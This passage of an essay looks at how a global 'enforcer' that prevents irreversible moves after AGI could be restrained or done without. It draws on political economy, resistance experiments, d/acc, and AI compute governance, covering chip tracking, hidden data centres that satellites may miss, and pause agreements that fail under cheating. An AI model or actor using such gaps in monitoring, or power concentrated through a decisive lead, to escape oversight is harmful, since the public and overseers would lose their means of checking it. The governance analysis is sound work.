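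Medieval Iceland had public laws and courts but no executive, so whoever won a case had to enforce the judgement with the help of allies. The system lasted about three centuries, and it worked while no family was too strong for its neighbours to discipline. By the thirteenth century, a few families had acquired most of the chieftaincies and were fighting one another for control, and Icelanders submitted to the king of Norway between 1262 and 1264.

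### A council that can depose its leader

Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, argues that a leader trying to win power should want to be removable, whereas Weingast's ruler would prefer that nobody could remove him. The leader needs people to fight for him, and they will only do so if they believe he will reward them afterwards. Once he has won, he will be tempted to keep the money he promised them. A council that could depose him for doing so makes his promise believable.

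In Myerson's main example, whoever rules an island collects 90 a year. A challenger arrives every five years on average, and a leader's chance of winning depends on how many captains each side has. Each battle costs each captain 5. In equilibrium, every leader recruits 30 captains and pays each of them 2.5 a year, so he spends 75 of his 90 on them.

A leader who has just won expects future income worth 100 to him today if he keeps paying his captains. If he pays them nothing, he keeps the full revenue until the next challenger defeats him, which is worth 360. The captains' threat to abandon him in the next battle is therefore far too weak to make him pay, and captains who understand this won't fight for him. If they can depose him at once, cheating is worth nothing and he does better to pay.

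The example compares three kinds of leader. An absolute leader deals with each captain separately, so the others don't learn when he cheats one of them. He can't recruit anyone if his rivals have more than about 12 captains. A leader whose captains meet and compare notes, but can punish him only by deserting him in the next battle, can compete against rivals with up to about 16 captains. A leader with a council that can depose him immediately can compete against rivals with up to about 38.

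This explains why a selfish leader might bind himself, but the limit protects only his supporters. The captains have no reason to care where the 90 comes from, as long as he shares it. They also wouldn't want many people to join them. Myerson finds that a ruling group whose members share the proceeds equally will have 18 members in equilibrium, not 30, because every newcomer takes a full share. A coalition that governed the first AGI might be reluctant to admit more countries for the same reason.

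The argument also assumes a leader who needs captains. A leader who could win without them would have no reason to create the council, and an enforcer already in power with no rivals would fear desertion in the next battle even less than Myerson's leader does.

### England after 1688

Weingast's own historical case is the Glorious Revolution. In the early 1680s, Charles II attacked the political strongholds of the Whigs, one of England's two parties, with the support of their opponents, the Tories. His successor, James II, then turned on the Tories as well. In 1688 seven prominent men from both parties invited the Dutch prince William of Orange to intervene, and James fled. The settlement listed the previous kings' abuses and declared that the crown could not suspend laws, raise taxes or keep a peacetime army without Parliament's consent. The two parties had been easy to divide, but they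 now had a list of acts that both regarded as breaches.

Weingast and the economist Douglass North had argued in 1989 that this settlement solved the crown's commitment problem. Charles II had stopped payments to many of his creditors in 1672. After 1688, a king who stopped payments would have to defy Parliament, where many of the lenders had influence. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and the interest rate on new long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in the early 1690s to about 3 per cent in the 1730s. North and Weingast's general claim, which PolicyEd's *Why Do Some Democracies Survive While Others Fail?* reproduces, is that a rule has very different effects depending on whether the sovereign can readily revise it.

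Economic historians have disputed the evidence. Gregory Clark found no break around 1688 in the returns on English land and private loans, though one would expect a break if property had suddenly become safer. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found that the government's borrowing costs stayed high and volatile for decades afterward.

Alejandra Irigoin and Regina Grafe raised a broader objection in *Bounded Leviathan* (2012), which compares England with Spain. They argue that the Spanish monarchy was already tightly bound, because it had to negotiate taxes with towns and territories that could refuse, whereas North and Weingast treat the kings of continental Europe as unrestrained predators. Spain's problem was that the crown had too little power to tax and coordinate, so more limits would not have helped. On this view, England stood out after 1688 because Parliament could both restrain the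 king and raise so much revenue.

These objections weaken the claim that the settlement made England rich more than the claim that monarchs kept to it. No later monarch tried to rule without Parliament, and none has vetoed a bill since 1708. The kings also had a continuing reason to comply, because they needed Parliament to vote taxes for their expensive wars with France.

But outside force helped to create this limit. William landed with about 15,000 soldiers, and James's commanders began to desert to him. An enforcer covering the whole world would face no such outside force. The settlement also left out people whose resistance the crown and Parliament did not need to fear, above all Catholics, who lost rights under it.

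Weingast (2005) observes in *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* that constitutions often emerge from crises like this one, but they usually do not succeed. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton estimated in 2009 that half of all national constitutions last less than nineteen years.

### Resistance in the laboratory

Historical cases are few and differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of repetition or communication. Cason and Mui tested both with students at Purdue University in the United States and Monash University in Australia. They recruited 378 participants and compared them with 144 from an earlier experiment. Participants played in groups of three, with one leader and two responders, for real money with the payoffs given above. The instructions used neutral terms and did not mention rulers or resistance. In some sessions, the responders could send each other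 private messages before acting, but only to say whether they intended to challenge.

The table shows how often leaders transgressed and how often both responders challenged a leader who had tried to divide them. It leaves out the first twenty rounds, when players were still learning.

| How long groups stayed together | Transgression, no messages | Transgression, messages | Joint resistance, no messages | Joint resistance, messages |
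|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 92.5% | 75.3% | 7.1% | 14.8% |
| Eight rounds | 79.8% | 60.1% | 8.4% | 16.0% |
| Random length, eight rounds on average | 87.9% | 53.2% | 9.5% | 26.9% |
| Fifty rounds | 67.4% | 44.3% | 14.0% | 22.4% |

Leaders quickly learned to divide the responders. In the first ten rounds, some tried to take from both responders, who defeated them 69 per cent of the time. In later rounds, more than 95 per cent of transgressions harmed one responder and benefited the other.

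The random-length games come closest to Weingast's theory, since nobody knew which round would be the last. After each round the game had a seven-in-eight chance of continuing, far above the one-quarter his theory requires for restraint to be an equilibrium. Yet in games without messages, leaders still transgressed 88 per cent of the time, not significantly less than when groups met only once.

Cason and Mui trace part of the problem to the leader's ability to use repetition too, by punishing a beneficiary who sides with the victim, which Weingast's analysis left out. They looked at eight-round games in which the leader transgressed in at least six rounds. Where only the beneficiary had challenged in the first round, the leader made that person the next victim in eight cases out of nine. To test whether fear of such punishment deterred resistance, they shuffled the responders' labels every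 round so that the leader couldn't tell who had resisted. In games without messages, joint resistance rose from 8.4 to 24.8 per cent.

Messages helped mainly when the person with something to lose sent one too, not just the victim. Joint resistance followed at most 4 per cent of the time in any type of game when only the victim announced a challenge, and 48 to 70 per cent of the time when both did.

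With these payoffs, a leader earns more in a single round by dividing the responders if the chance of joint resistance is below 25 per cent. Only one average in the table is above that, which largely explains why leaders kept dividing them. Free conversation made a much larger difference. In *Rich communication, social motivations, and coordinated resistance against divide-and-conquer* (Cason and Mui, 2015), letting responders write what they liked raised joint resistance from 15 to 58 per cent. At that rate, a leader can expect about 3.4 a round from dividing them, compared with 6 from not doing so.

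A ruler who can read the messages regains much of this advantage. When experimenters let leaders see what responders wrote, responders changed what they wrote, and leaders used the messages to choose their victims. Cason and Mui cite a Chinese rule requiring microblog users to register under their real names to illustrate why rulers want to watch such conversations.

Experiments with students playing for about $30 can't show how often people will risk prison. The leaders also risked less than real rulers do, since a defeated leader lost one round's earnings and stayed in the role. The results do not seem to depend on the players being individuals. *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game* (Cason and Mui, 2015) found the same rates of transgression and resistance when each player was a group deciding together.

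Rulers may also fail to give way when they should. Chatziathanasiou, Hippel and Kurschilgen (2020), in *Do Rights to Resistance Discipline the Elites?*, let low-status players overturn an unequal ranking by disobeying together. High-status players could have prevented this by sharing more, but on average they shared too little. A ruler who misjudges how much his subjects will tolerate may therefore break a limit he would gain by keeping.

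### Dividing the people who deliberate

In a long reflection, the groups able to resist might be the members of the coalition that set up the enforcer. But the deliberation would also create factions, most obviously people who want to settle the stars soon and people who want to wait. The enforcer could easily set them against each other by offering the impatient faction permission to launch in return for help in suppressing everyone else, or by offering the cautious faction a longer ban on the same terms. Weingast's ruler has to pay B out of what he took from A, whereas an enforcer that decides who may launch can grant very valuable favours while giving up almost nothing.

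Defining a breach would be harder than it was in 1689. If the enforcer may suppress only "dangerous" research, the factions could disagree about every case. They could agree much more easily that the enforcer had broken a rule against launching its own spacecraft, staying in office after a fixed date or keeping more than a set number of interceptors. But the worst abuses of a deliberation, such as burying an inconvenient argument, are often the hardest to count. Everyone might suspect such an abuse without knowing whether anyone else did.

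An enforcer could also advance in small steps. A group loses 1 by resisting, so if it weighs that against only the latest loss, it will never resist a loss of 0.5. Twelve such steps take the full 6. Groups can prevent this only by responding to the first step as they would to the full loss, which they are more likely to do if the rule is exact.

The members must also be strong enough together to remove the enforcer, even though it can defeat any group likely to defect. Suppose ten members each have a strength of 10, the enforcer has 60, and no more than five members would defect together. The enforcer can stop those five, but any seven members can remove it. If each member independently has an 80 per cent chance of joining the resistance, at least seven will join 88 per cent of the time. If each has a 60 per cent chance, that falls to 38 per cent. If the enforcer buys off four members, the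 remaining six are too few to remove it.

The enforcer's threats would be more convincing against one member than against all of them. Erturk, an economist who studies how elites restrain the states they rely on, argues that a state's threat is credible only if carrying it out would not harm the state too much, and that elites can increase that harm by jointly refusing to comply. They can also strengthen the threats that serve their common interest by complying with them. Members of a coalition could use this to keep the enforcer effective against rogue launches but weak against themselves, provided that they agreed on which threats served to stop rogue launches and which served to control members.

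### When the limit stops holding

A self-enforcing limit disappears if the numbers behind it change enough, even if everyone remembers the rule and nobody has repealed it. One of those numbers is the ruler's payoff from successfully breaking the limit. Weingast's ruler gets 6 by keeping the limit and 8 by dividing the groups, so a 25 per cent chance of joint resistance is enough to deter him. If success were worth 100 to an enforcer, because it would then control the resources of other stars, only a chance above 94 per cent would deter it.

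Larger bribes have a similar effect on the groups. By accepting a bribe instead of resisting, a group would gain g this year but would then lose L in every later year. It refuses the bribe if δ is at least g/(g + L). If the yearly loss is 6, this threshold is 25 per cent for a gain of 2 and 90 per cent for a gain of 54.

The groups must also expect to remain able to resist, because B's only reward for defending A is that A can defend B later. If r is the chance that joint resistance will still be possible a year from now, the condition becomes δr ≥ g/(g + L). With the small bribe, the limit survives even if r is quite low. With the large bribe, a group that values next year at 95 per cent of this year will abandon its partner now if it expects a yearly chance of just over 5 per cent that the enforcer will become too strong to resist. The limit can therefore fail while joint resistance could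 still succeed.

The last condition is the hardest to meet during a long reflection. Successful resistance in the game returns the stolen wealth, which is why a group gets 7 by joining in. If the enforcer has launched probes of its own and nobody can recall them, removing it returns nothing. Each victim then gets 2 if it acquiesces and 1 if it resists, so neither resists unless it wants revenge or fears something worse. Groups would have to act on preparations for an irreversible move, such as an unexplained shipyard or a fleet larger than the rules allow. The enforcer can always say, perhaps truthfully, that it needs the ships to intercept someone else's probe.

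## Doing without a guardian

Every answer so far involves keeping the enforcer and restraining it. Some writers would rather not have one. They reject the dilemma's first premise, that deliberation is safe only if something can stop every actor capable of an irreversible move. People kept arguing about how to live while farming, printing and steam power spread, although nobody could have reversed those changes. A guardian might harm deliberation more than the changes it prevented would have.

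### Hanson's frozen world

Hanson made this case in 2021 on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He starts by observing that irreversible change is ordinary. Because people share expectations and desires, they make many small choices in the same direction. Within a few decades these choices add up to changes that are extremely hard to undo. Nobody decided that American cities should depend on cars, for example, but ending that dependence would now mean rebuilding most of them.

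An enforcer might prevent nuclear war by watching a few governments and factories, but to prevent all broad change for centuries, it would have to supervise what whole populations build, buy and believe. Hanson thinks coordination on that scale would count as "world government".

People living under such a government would also get used to a static world of discussion about values, and many would come to think it right or even ideal, so the reflection would shape the values it was supposed to examine. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, any small group could block that, and the reflection might go on forever. Suppose the first generation has an even chance of ending it, and each later generation, being more used to it, has half the chance of the one before. The probability that it never ends is then 29 per cent. If every generation had an even chance, the probability that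 it outlasted ten generations would be about one in a thousand.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of *What We Owe the Future*, Hanson distinguishes two ways values could stop changing. One power could take over the world and impose its own values, or competition between many groups could slowly make the fittest values the most common. MacAskill wants institutions strong enough to hold back the second. Hanson replies that those institutions could bring about the first, and much sooner. MacAskill recognises a "lock-in paradox", in which society must lock in some institutions to avoid a worse lock-in, but Hanson complains that MacAskill never considers the danger from the regulators themselves.

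Even an endless reflection would probably be better than extinction, but this common defence doesn't help much, because MacAskill and Ord would begin the reflection only after humanity had made extinction very unlikely. A better answer is that Hanson's argument applies to centuries. He allows that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time, and a pause of some months would end before ordinary change had added up to much.

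### A reflection already under way

Hanson's argument is mostly negative. Goldstein and Salib offer an alternative, in which markets and democratic governments manage even the settlement of space. In markets, people reveal knowledge they could not put into words when they choose between products at different prices. Elections let people remove bad rulers without bloodshed, as Popper wanted. Voters don't need to know which policy is best, only that things are going badly. Losers accept the result because they expect another chance to win.

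Goldstein and Salib think moral views can improve in a similar way. A visionary who retreats to the desert to protect his convictions may die without followers, while one who preaches to everybody can win converts but risks hearing an argument that changes his own mind. If open exchange favours true ideas over merely catchy ones, moral views should improve over time.

On this account, liberal societies have been reflecting for centuries, and Goldstein and Salib are unsure what new process the advocates of a long reflection are proposing. If the advocates want society to avoid major change while it reflects, they would have to block even modest economic growth. An economy growing at 3 per cent a year becomes more than 360 times larger in 200 years, so a 200-year reflection meant to prepare for change on that scale would first have to prevent it.

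A superintelligence might instead do millions of years' worth of reflection in an hour. Goldstein and Salib ask what would happen if people disliked its conclusions. If they had to obey, the machine would be a guardian in Plato's sense. If it could only argue its case, it might not persuade many of them.

Goldstein and Salib have a related worry about viatopia. Under MacAskill's formal definition, a viatopia must have an expected value at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. They imagine a small group with good morals that could seize power and steer society indefinitely. The coup has a 20 per cent chance of success, and success would bring 50 per cent of the best possible value. Liberal institutions would bring 45 per cent for certain. The coup's expected value is only 10 per cent, but it is the only option that could produce a viatopia, and Goldstein and Salib are unsure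 which option MacAskill's view recommends. The example shows that the threshold would be a bad decision rule. But MacAskill offers it as a definition of a good halfway stage, and he can keep that definition while choosing the option with the higher expected value.

Goldstein and Salib's answer to the fear of lock-in matters most for the first premise. The best-known technical case for lock-in, by Lukas Finnveden and two colleagues, assumes a "dominant institution" with uncontested military and economic power. Goldstein and Salib reply that no such institution has ever existed, and that elections, separated powers and individual rights help to prevent one from forming. They also point to Karl Marx, who saw real trends towards low wages and concentrated ownership but wrongly predicted that these trends would end in crisis. Liberal societies responded with growth, welfare states and the break-up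 of monopolies.

### Making dangerous moves fail

Elections can't correct a mistake that kills the voters. Defensive technology could fill part of that gap by making dangerous acts fail, so that nobody has to forbid them. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed, that some technologies can offset the harm done by others, and that the pursuit of profit will not automatically produce the right ones. His programme, "d/acc" (defensive, or decentralised, acceleration), favours things like vaccines, cleaner indoor air and software that is hard to hack.

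Defences can greatly reduce the risk of disaster without surveillance. Suppose the thousand groups in the earlier probe example release engineered germs instead, at the same rate, and that vaccines and air filters contain 99 releases in every hundred. The chance of avoiding disaster rises from 37 to 99 per cent over one century, and is still 90 per cent over ten centuries. This assumes that each failure of the defences is independent of the others. If one germ could get past the defences everywhere, the first group to find and release it would cause a disaster.

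Buterin also thinks that defence encourages free government. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he contrasted island powers, which were safe enough to be open and democratic, with the peoples of the Mongolian steppe, who had to conquer or be conquered. But a sea that keeps out foreign armies does not restrain a country's own government. Britain fits Buterin's pattern better than Japan, whose rulers used the sea to shut the world out for two centuries.

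In his latest statement, *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Buterin argues against something very like a volunteer guardian. The blogger Scott Alexander had defended, as a last resort, a "Plan C" in which the AI companies most concerned with safety would race ahead, pause together near the point of danger, use their lead to make one system safe, and release it just before less careful rivals caught up. Buterin thinks this is equivalent to an openly nationalist race, because in both cases people who are sure of their own goodness hurry to build dangerous AI first. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he expects that if several laboratories adopted the plan, each would start to see faster work or weaker safeguards at the others as a threat.

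In a passage quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander answers that he would prefer a mutual pause that included governments, and that his second choice would be a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He accepts that the companies might fail to agree on one. His answer shows that he does not want a race, but it does not explain how rivals who distrust one another's judgement would decide whose system to release.

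Buterin would instead distribute defensive AI tools so widely that no organisation had a decisive advantage. He also suggests splitting a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, between several jurisdictions. This would give some of the jurisdictions a veto over the model's use until somebody assembled a complete copy. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) adds cryptographic checks and cross-border oversight to these proposals.

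An online response, *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc*, objects that a large group can build everything a small group can, and more. Households can use solar panels, for instance, but only a large organisation can manufacture them. This doesn't refute Buterin, since small defenders don't have to match a large attacker if they can make an attack not worthwhile. But the defenders would depend on whoever makes their tools, and a manufacturer that could withhold or sabotage everyone's defences would have some of a guardian's power.

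Defence also works only where there is something to defend. No vaccine or firewall can stop a probe bound for an uninhabited star, because the probe attacks nobody. Interceptors waiting at the star might stop it, but someone would have to reach the star first to put them there, and whether to do that is much of what the deliberation was supposed to decide. Buterin doubts that defence is enough against superintelligence. In a January 2025 essay reported by Bitcoinist, he wrote that "we can't just accelerate the good" and called for liability rules and regulation as well. If those proved too weak, he would consider a worldwide "soft pause" that cut available computing power by at least 90 per cent for a year or two. Somebody would have to be able to switch off the chips, including those whose owners objected. Defensive technology could therefore do much of a guardian's work, but not all of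 it.

### What competition would decide

MacAskill argues, in a passage that Hanson quotes, that an entirely laissez-faire approach would let cultural evolution dictate the future. Ideologies that produced the most military power and tried to eliminate their competitors would eventually suppress the rest. The same thing could happen without a war. Suppose two communities start at the same size. One grows by 2 per cent a year because it holds back while it deliberates, and the other grows by 3 per cent. The second will be seven times as large after 200 years and about 17,000 times as large after a thousand. The first may reach wiser conclusions, but it will have very little to apply them to by comparison. Farming probably spread partly this way. Early farmers were often shorter and sicker than foragers, but there were soon many more of them.

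This reply partly assumes what Hanson disputes. He agrees that competition may make values converge in the long run, but expects central regulators to make them converge faster. He also does not regard the competitive future as a disaster, and has said he would prefer an unregulated economy of emulated human brains to an eternal long reflection. Anyone who objects that people today would hate the values of such an economy is assuming that the values of people today should prevail over those of their descendants.

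The reply does answer Goldstein and Salib's argument, because their hope for moral progress depends on open exchange rewarding better views, while growth favors whatever grows, whether or not its views are better. The essay *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other than preventing the risk of extinction?* adds that values changed in the past partly because children did not fully inherit their parents' values. After AGI, designers may be able to choose the preferences of most new minds, and good arguments will have little effect on citizens designed to ignore them.

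Goldstein and Salib respond that liberalism doesn't need moral progress, since markets make even selfish people better off. But here they are the ones assuming what is in dispute, because they measure welfare by whether people get what they prefer, and the purpose of a long reflection is to find out what is worth preferring. They acknowledge that lock-in would be more worrying on other theories of welfare.

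### If one competitor wins

Their point that no institution has ever been dominant comes from a world without AGI, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if one state or company developed AGI well before the rest. Liberal institutions also restrain a government much more at home than abroad. Britain was among the most liberal countries of the nineteenth century, and by 1913 it ruled nearly a quarter of the world's people. Buterin begins his essay with a similar observation, that people outside Europe learned in the nineteenth century what it meant to face industrialised opponents without industry of their own.

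Goldstein and Salib mainly consider a dominant institution that most of the world's powers agree to set up, and they reasonably ask why anyone would agree. But the project board in MacAskill and Hadshar's scenario needs nobody's agreement, because it gains its lead before others can react. The scenario is speculative, but it is the hardest reply to Goldstein and Salib to answer. It describes a way for a dominant institution to arise that they could not see, without assuming anything about which values are best.

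It is much less useful as an argument for a guardian. An enforcer able to stop every competitor from winning would have won already, and Hanson's warning about regulators would fully apply to it. Such an enforcer is worth creating only if its founders can choose and bind it better than chance would choose the winner of a race. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Being Against Handoverism* that every alternative to letting AIs take charge, except not building superintelligent AI at all, is at least as bad or would collapse. But a single developer could also defeat a plan not to build it, so that plan would need an enforcer able to stop every developer, unless they all chose to hold back.

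### Forbidding only a few acts

A reflection could also allow ordinary change and forbid only acts that nobody could ever undo, which is roughly how Aird defended it. This answers Hanson's first two steps, since an enforcer with so few acts to prevent would not have to supervise what people buy and believe. It also answers the objection about growth. If humanity's energy use grew by 3 per cent a year, it would take about a thousand years to reach the Sun's entire output. A ban on leaving the solar system would therefore leave room for centuries of growth, though not for the 10,000 years that MacAskill once imagined.

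A weaker form of Hanson's last two steps still holds. People in a growing, changing society would not get used to stasis, but they could get used to the ban, and a small group might still be able to prevent its repeal.

The narrow version also gives up part of what made the long reflection attractive. Ordinary change would keep shaping people's values while they deliberated, so their conclusions might depend as much on their machines and cities as on their arguments. The list is also short only if "irreversible" is defined strictly. If it means impossible to undo with any amount of effort, the list covers extinction, a probe that nobody can catch, and perhaps little else. If it includes whatever would take prohibitive resources to undo, Hanson's ordinary changes return to the list, along with his world government.

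## How much force does preventing irreversible moves take?

Limiting an enforcer to preventing a short list of acts narrows its job but doesn't necessarily make it easier. If a few inspectors could prevent everything on the list, premise 2 of the guardian's dilemma would fail, because the enforcer would not have to be stronger than every likely coalition. Premise 3 would also matter less, because the enforcer would have little strength to use for other purposes. The four moves that cause the most concern require very different amounts of force to prevent: launching self-replicating probes, building a superintelligence that nobody can correct, releasing a weapon that kills on a vast scale, and letting values or populations drift until nobody can reverse the result.

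### Self-replicating probes

Nobody can launch a self-replicating probe yet. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) describes a team of different robots and suggests that idealistic groups might pay to send probes to nearby stars. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020) describes a probe that could copy part of itself using current or nearly current technology. For now, any such project would need a rocket. According to the investment firm a16z, only 14 organisations successfully launched more than one orbital-class rocket in 2025. Governments could therefore stop a probe by inspecting cargo at launch sites, which takes about as much force as a customs service has.

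That would no longer be enough once there were mines and factories in space. The online essay *3 stages of competition for the long term future* considers a country or company that secretly builds a swarm of solar panels around the Sun. It gives the builder only about a 20 per cent chance of passing this off as asteroid mining, and even then not for long. But in the essay's model, the area of the panels grows about 80-fold in four years, so a rival who noticed after only that long would have to spend $40 billion to match an initial $500 million.

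The time left to stop a probe depends mainly on its speed. The probe in the earlier example, at 90 per cent of the speed of light, would reach the nearest star in under five years, and an interceptor at 99 per cent would have to leave within about five months of its launch to get there first. But accelerating a one-tonne probe to 90 per cent of the speed of light takes at least as much energy as the world's power stations generate in a year, which would be hard to hide. The 2012 paper assumes 1 per cent of the speed of light. Reaching that speed takes about twenty minutes' worth of the world's electricity, but the journey lasts about 425 years, and an interceptor ten times as fast could leave 380 years after the probe and still arrive first.

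A large space industry could easily power fast probes. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill estimates that sending small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy, and to other galaxies, would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's energy output.

A fleet of interceptors that could catch probes could also threaten cities. At 10 per cent of the speed of light, each kilogram of an interceptor carries about seven times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb.

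### A superintelligence that nobody can correct

Few organisations can train the most capable AI models, but stopping only the leader would not be enough. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody else did, the next contender would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

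The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10²². It would also require any group of more than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, or the equivalent, to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Better algorithms make such limits harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a project that needs 10,000 H100s today would need about 1,000 in two years and 100 in just over four.

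According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellites can spot the large cooling equipment at a site with 10,000 H100s, which draws about 10 megawatts. At a site with 1,000, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The 10,000 figure comes from a single open-source study, and intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

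An enforcer would do best to act before training ends. Afterwards, the developer can copy the model to other computers, and the enforcer would have to control how people run AI as well as how they train it.

### Weapons of mass killing

The force needed to stop a weapon depends largely on how scarce its ingredients are. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and producing the uranium or plutonium takes large plants that inspectors can watch. Germ weapons can be made without such plants. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspectors, but secretly kept tens of thousands of people working on germ weapons. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

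Scher and colleagues expect AI to enable some attacks that are cheap and too hard to defend against, and suggest biological weapons as an example. Attackers may have the advantage for a while even where defences eventually succeed. If the ingredients for such weapons were common and defences were weak, an enforcer would have to watch everyone able to use those ingredients. Good vaccines and air filters would greatly reduce that need.

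### Gradual change

No single actor is to blame for slow change. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, uses the term "evolutionary future" for one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. One of his examples is a population of digital minds that copy themselves and compete for work. Over time, the most common minds would be those that worked hardest, whatever else they had lost. Another is a race to settle space, won by whoever puts all their resources into settling more of it.

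Such change could be fast by human standards. If digital minds doubled in number every month, there would be 4,096 times as many after a year. People may also be able to change themselves permanently, as in MacAskill's example of a religious zealot who makes himself unable to doubt his faith. To prevent all this, an enforcer would need authority over who may create new minds and what people may do to their own.

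| Move | Who could make it | How visible it is | Last chance to stop it | What stopping it takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launching a probe | Nobody yet; later, anyone with factories in space | Obvious from Earth, less so from an asteroid mine | Months after launch if it is fast, centuries if slow | Cargo inspection now, patrols or interceptors later |
| Building an uncorrectable superintelligence | A few companies and states, but more as costs fall | Large data centres are easy to see, small or hidden ones are not | Before training ends | Tracking chips, inspecting sites and responding to cheats |
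| Releasing a mass-casualty weapon | Nine states for nuclear weapons; for germs, states and perhaps some skilled groups | Nuclear plants are fairly visible, germ laboratories are not | Before a missile launch, or early in an outbreak | Control of ingredients, defences and, if those fail, mass surveillance |
| Gradual change in values or population | Everybody together | Clear only in hindsight or in statistics | No clear deadline, but reversal gets steadily harder | Authority over work, reproduction and the design of minds |

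An enforcer responsible for all four would need the powers in the last row, which are close to those of the world government that Hanson fears. Exempting gradual change would probably do more to keep the enforcer weak than any improvement in inspection. This exemption is easier to justify for a deliberation of months than for one of centuries.

### Assadi's three conditions

Assadi argues that competition will decide the future unless at least one of three conditions holds: a world government, strong coordination between many powers, or a strong advantage for defence. The chance of an evolutionary future is therefore at least

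P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither)

Someone who gave each condition an even chance would have to put the risk at 12.5 per cent or more. It could be higher because meeting a condition only makes it possible to avoid such a future. For instance, a world government might never use its power to do so, or might collapse after a million years.

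World government requires the strongest enforcer, since its monopoly on force lets it ban practices that would otherwise win. Coordination can work with no authority above the parties. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They policed the arrangement themselves. But a fisher who took another's spot lost his neighbour only a day's catch, and the neighbour could complain the next morning, whereas nobody gets a second chance to stop a superintelligence. To prevent such irreversible moves, the cooperating states would need enough joint strength to stop a cheat at the first attempt, even if no single body commanded it. Assadi admits that the line between such an arrangement and a world government can be blurred.

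If defence were much easier than attack, communities could ignore their competitors. For thousands of years the sea protected the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands from farming peoples, who had no ships that could reach them. Such defence needs no enforcer, and it would protect people from an enforcer that tried to rule them. But it would also protect a hidden laboratory from the enforcer. In space, strong defence could itself make a launch irreversible. MacAskill thinks star systems may be so easy to defend that whoever settles them first could keep them indefinitely.

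If attack has the advantage, a small enforcer may be able to police much larger powers, but a small group of defectors may also be able to defeat the enforcer. Wealth is a poor guide to the strength of either. Assadi notes that North Korea has far more influence than would be expected from its economy, because it has nuclear weapons and can shell Seoul.

### Inspection without an army

Unarmed inspectors can't rule anybody. The usual model for such inspection is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to bombs. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, recommends a similar standard for AI chips: the equipment should reveal tampering, even if it cannot prevent it.

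But somebody has to act on what the inspectors find. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what should happen after a violation is discovered. Scher and colleagues can keep their inspectors weak because powerful states would enforce the agreement. Enforcement would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and members could disrupt the offender's project if those failed.

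Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled a response that needs no weapons. Two countries pause AI development, and if one secretly resumes, the other resumes too. The follower starts six months behind but would need twelve months to catch up with a paused leader, because it learns less from the leader as the gap closes. Computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a secret project would move faster the later it began. After a two-year pause, the follower could catch up in 5.7 months.

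Halving the time a country has to respond doubles the monitoring needed to deter cheating. In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than a country gains from cooperating once the response time falls below 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. The pause could last 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much, but it could not begin if monitoring cost twice as much.

These inputs are illustrative, but the model shows a general weakness in punishing a cheat by racing. In Gan's main scenario, a race that began at the start of the pause would carry an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. At that risk, the leader would rather let the cheat go ahead than join in, so threatening to race doesn't deter cheating. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and by month 10.4 monitoring is too expensive. The more dangerous the forbidden project is, the more an agreement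 needs some other way to stop it.

### When a chokepoint gives power over people

Control of a scarce input might stop dangerous projects before anyone has to attack them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think that controllers could track every new AI chip from the factory, or halt production if tracking failed. This would take far less force than defeating every state that wants chips, if the governments hosting the factories cooperated.

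A chokepoint can still give its controller wider power. SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative, was founded to make it easier for banks to send each other payment messages. But in 2012 it disconnected Iranian banks under European sanctions, and a decade later it disconnected several Russian ones. Control of an input gives power over the people who depend on it if they cannot get it elsewhere and the controller can cut off one user while supplying the rest.

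Controlling chip factories gives an enforcer power over chip users only slowly, because chips already sold keep working. A remote licence would give it that power at once. Ansari describes designs in which circuits on the chip hold an allowance that runs down with each computation. Once hospitals, newspapers and armies depend on AI, whoever renews the allowances could shut any of them down by refusing to renew. If digital minds ran on the chips, the same body could decide which minds kept running.

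One remedy is a cap that applies to every chip and that nobody can lift, since much of the controller's power comes from being able to make exceptions. But a cap fixed at the factory would become too loose as algorithms improved, and anyone who could tighten it later would regain some of that power.

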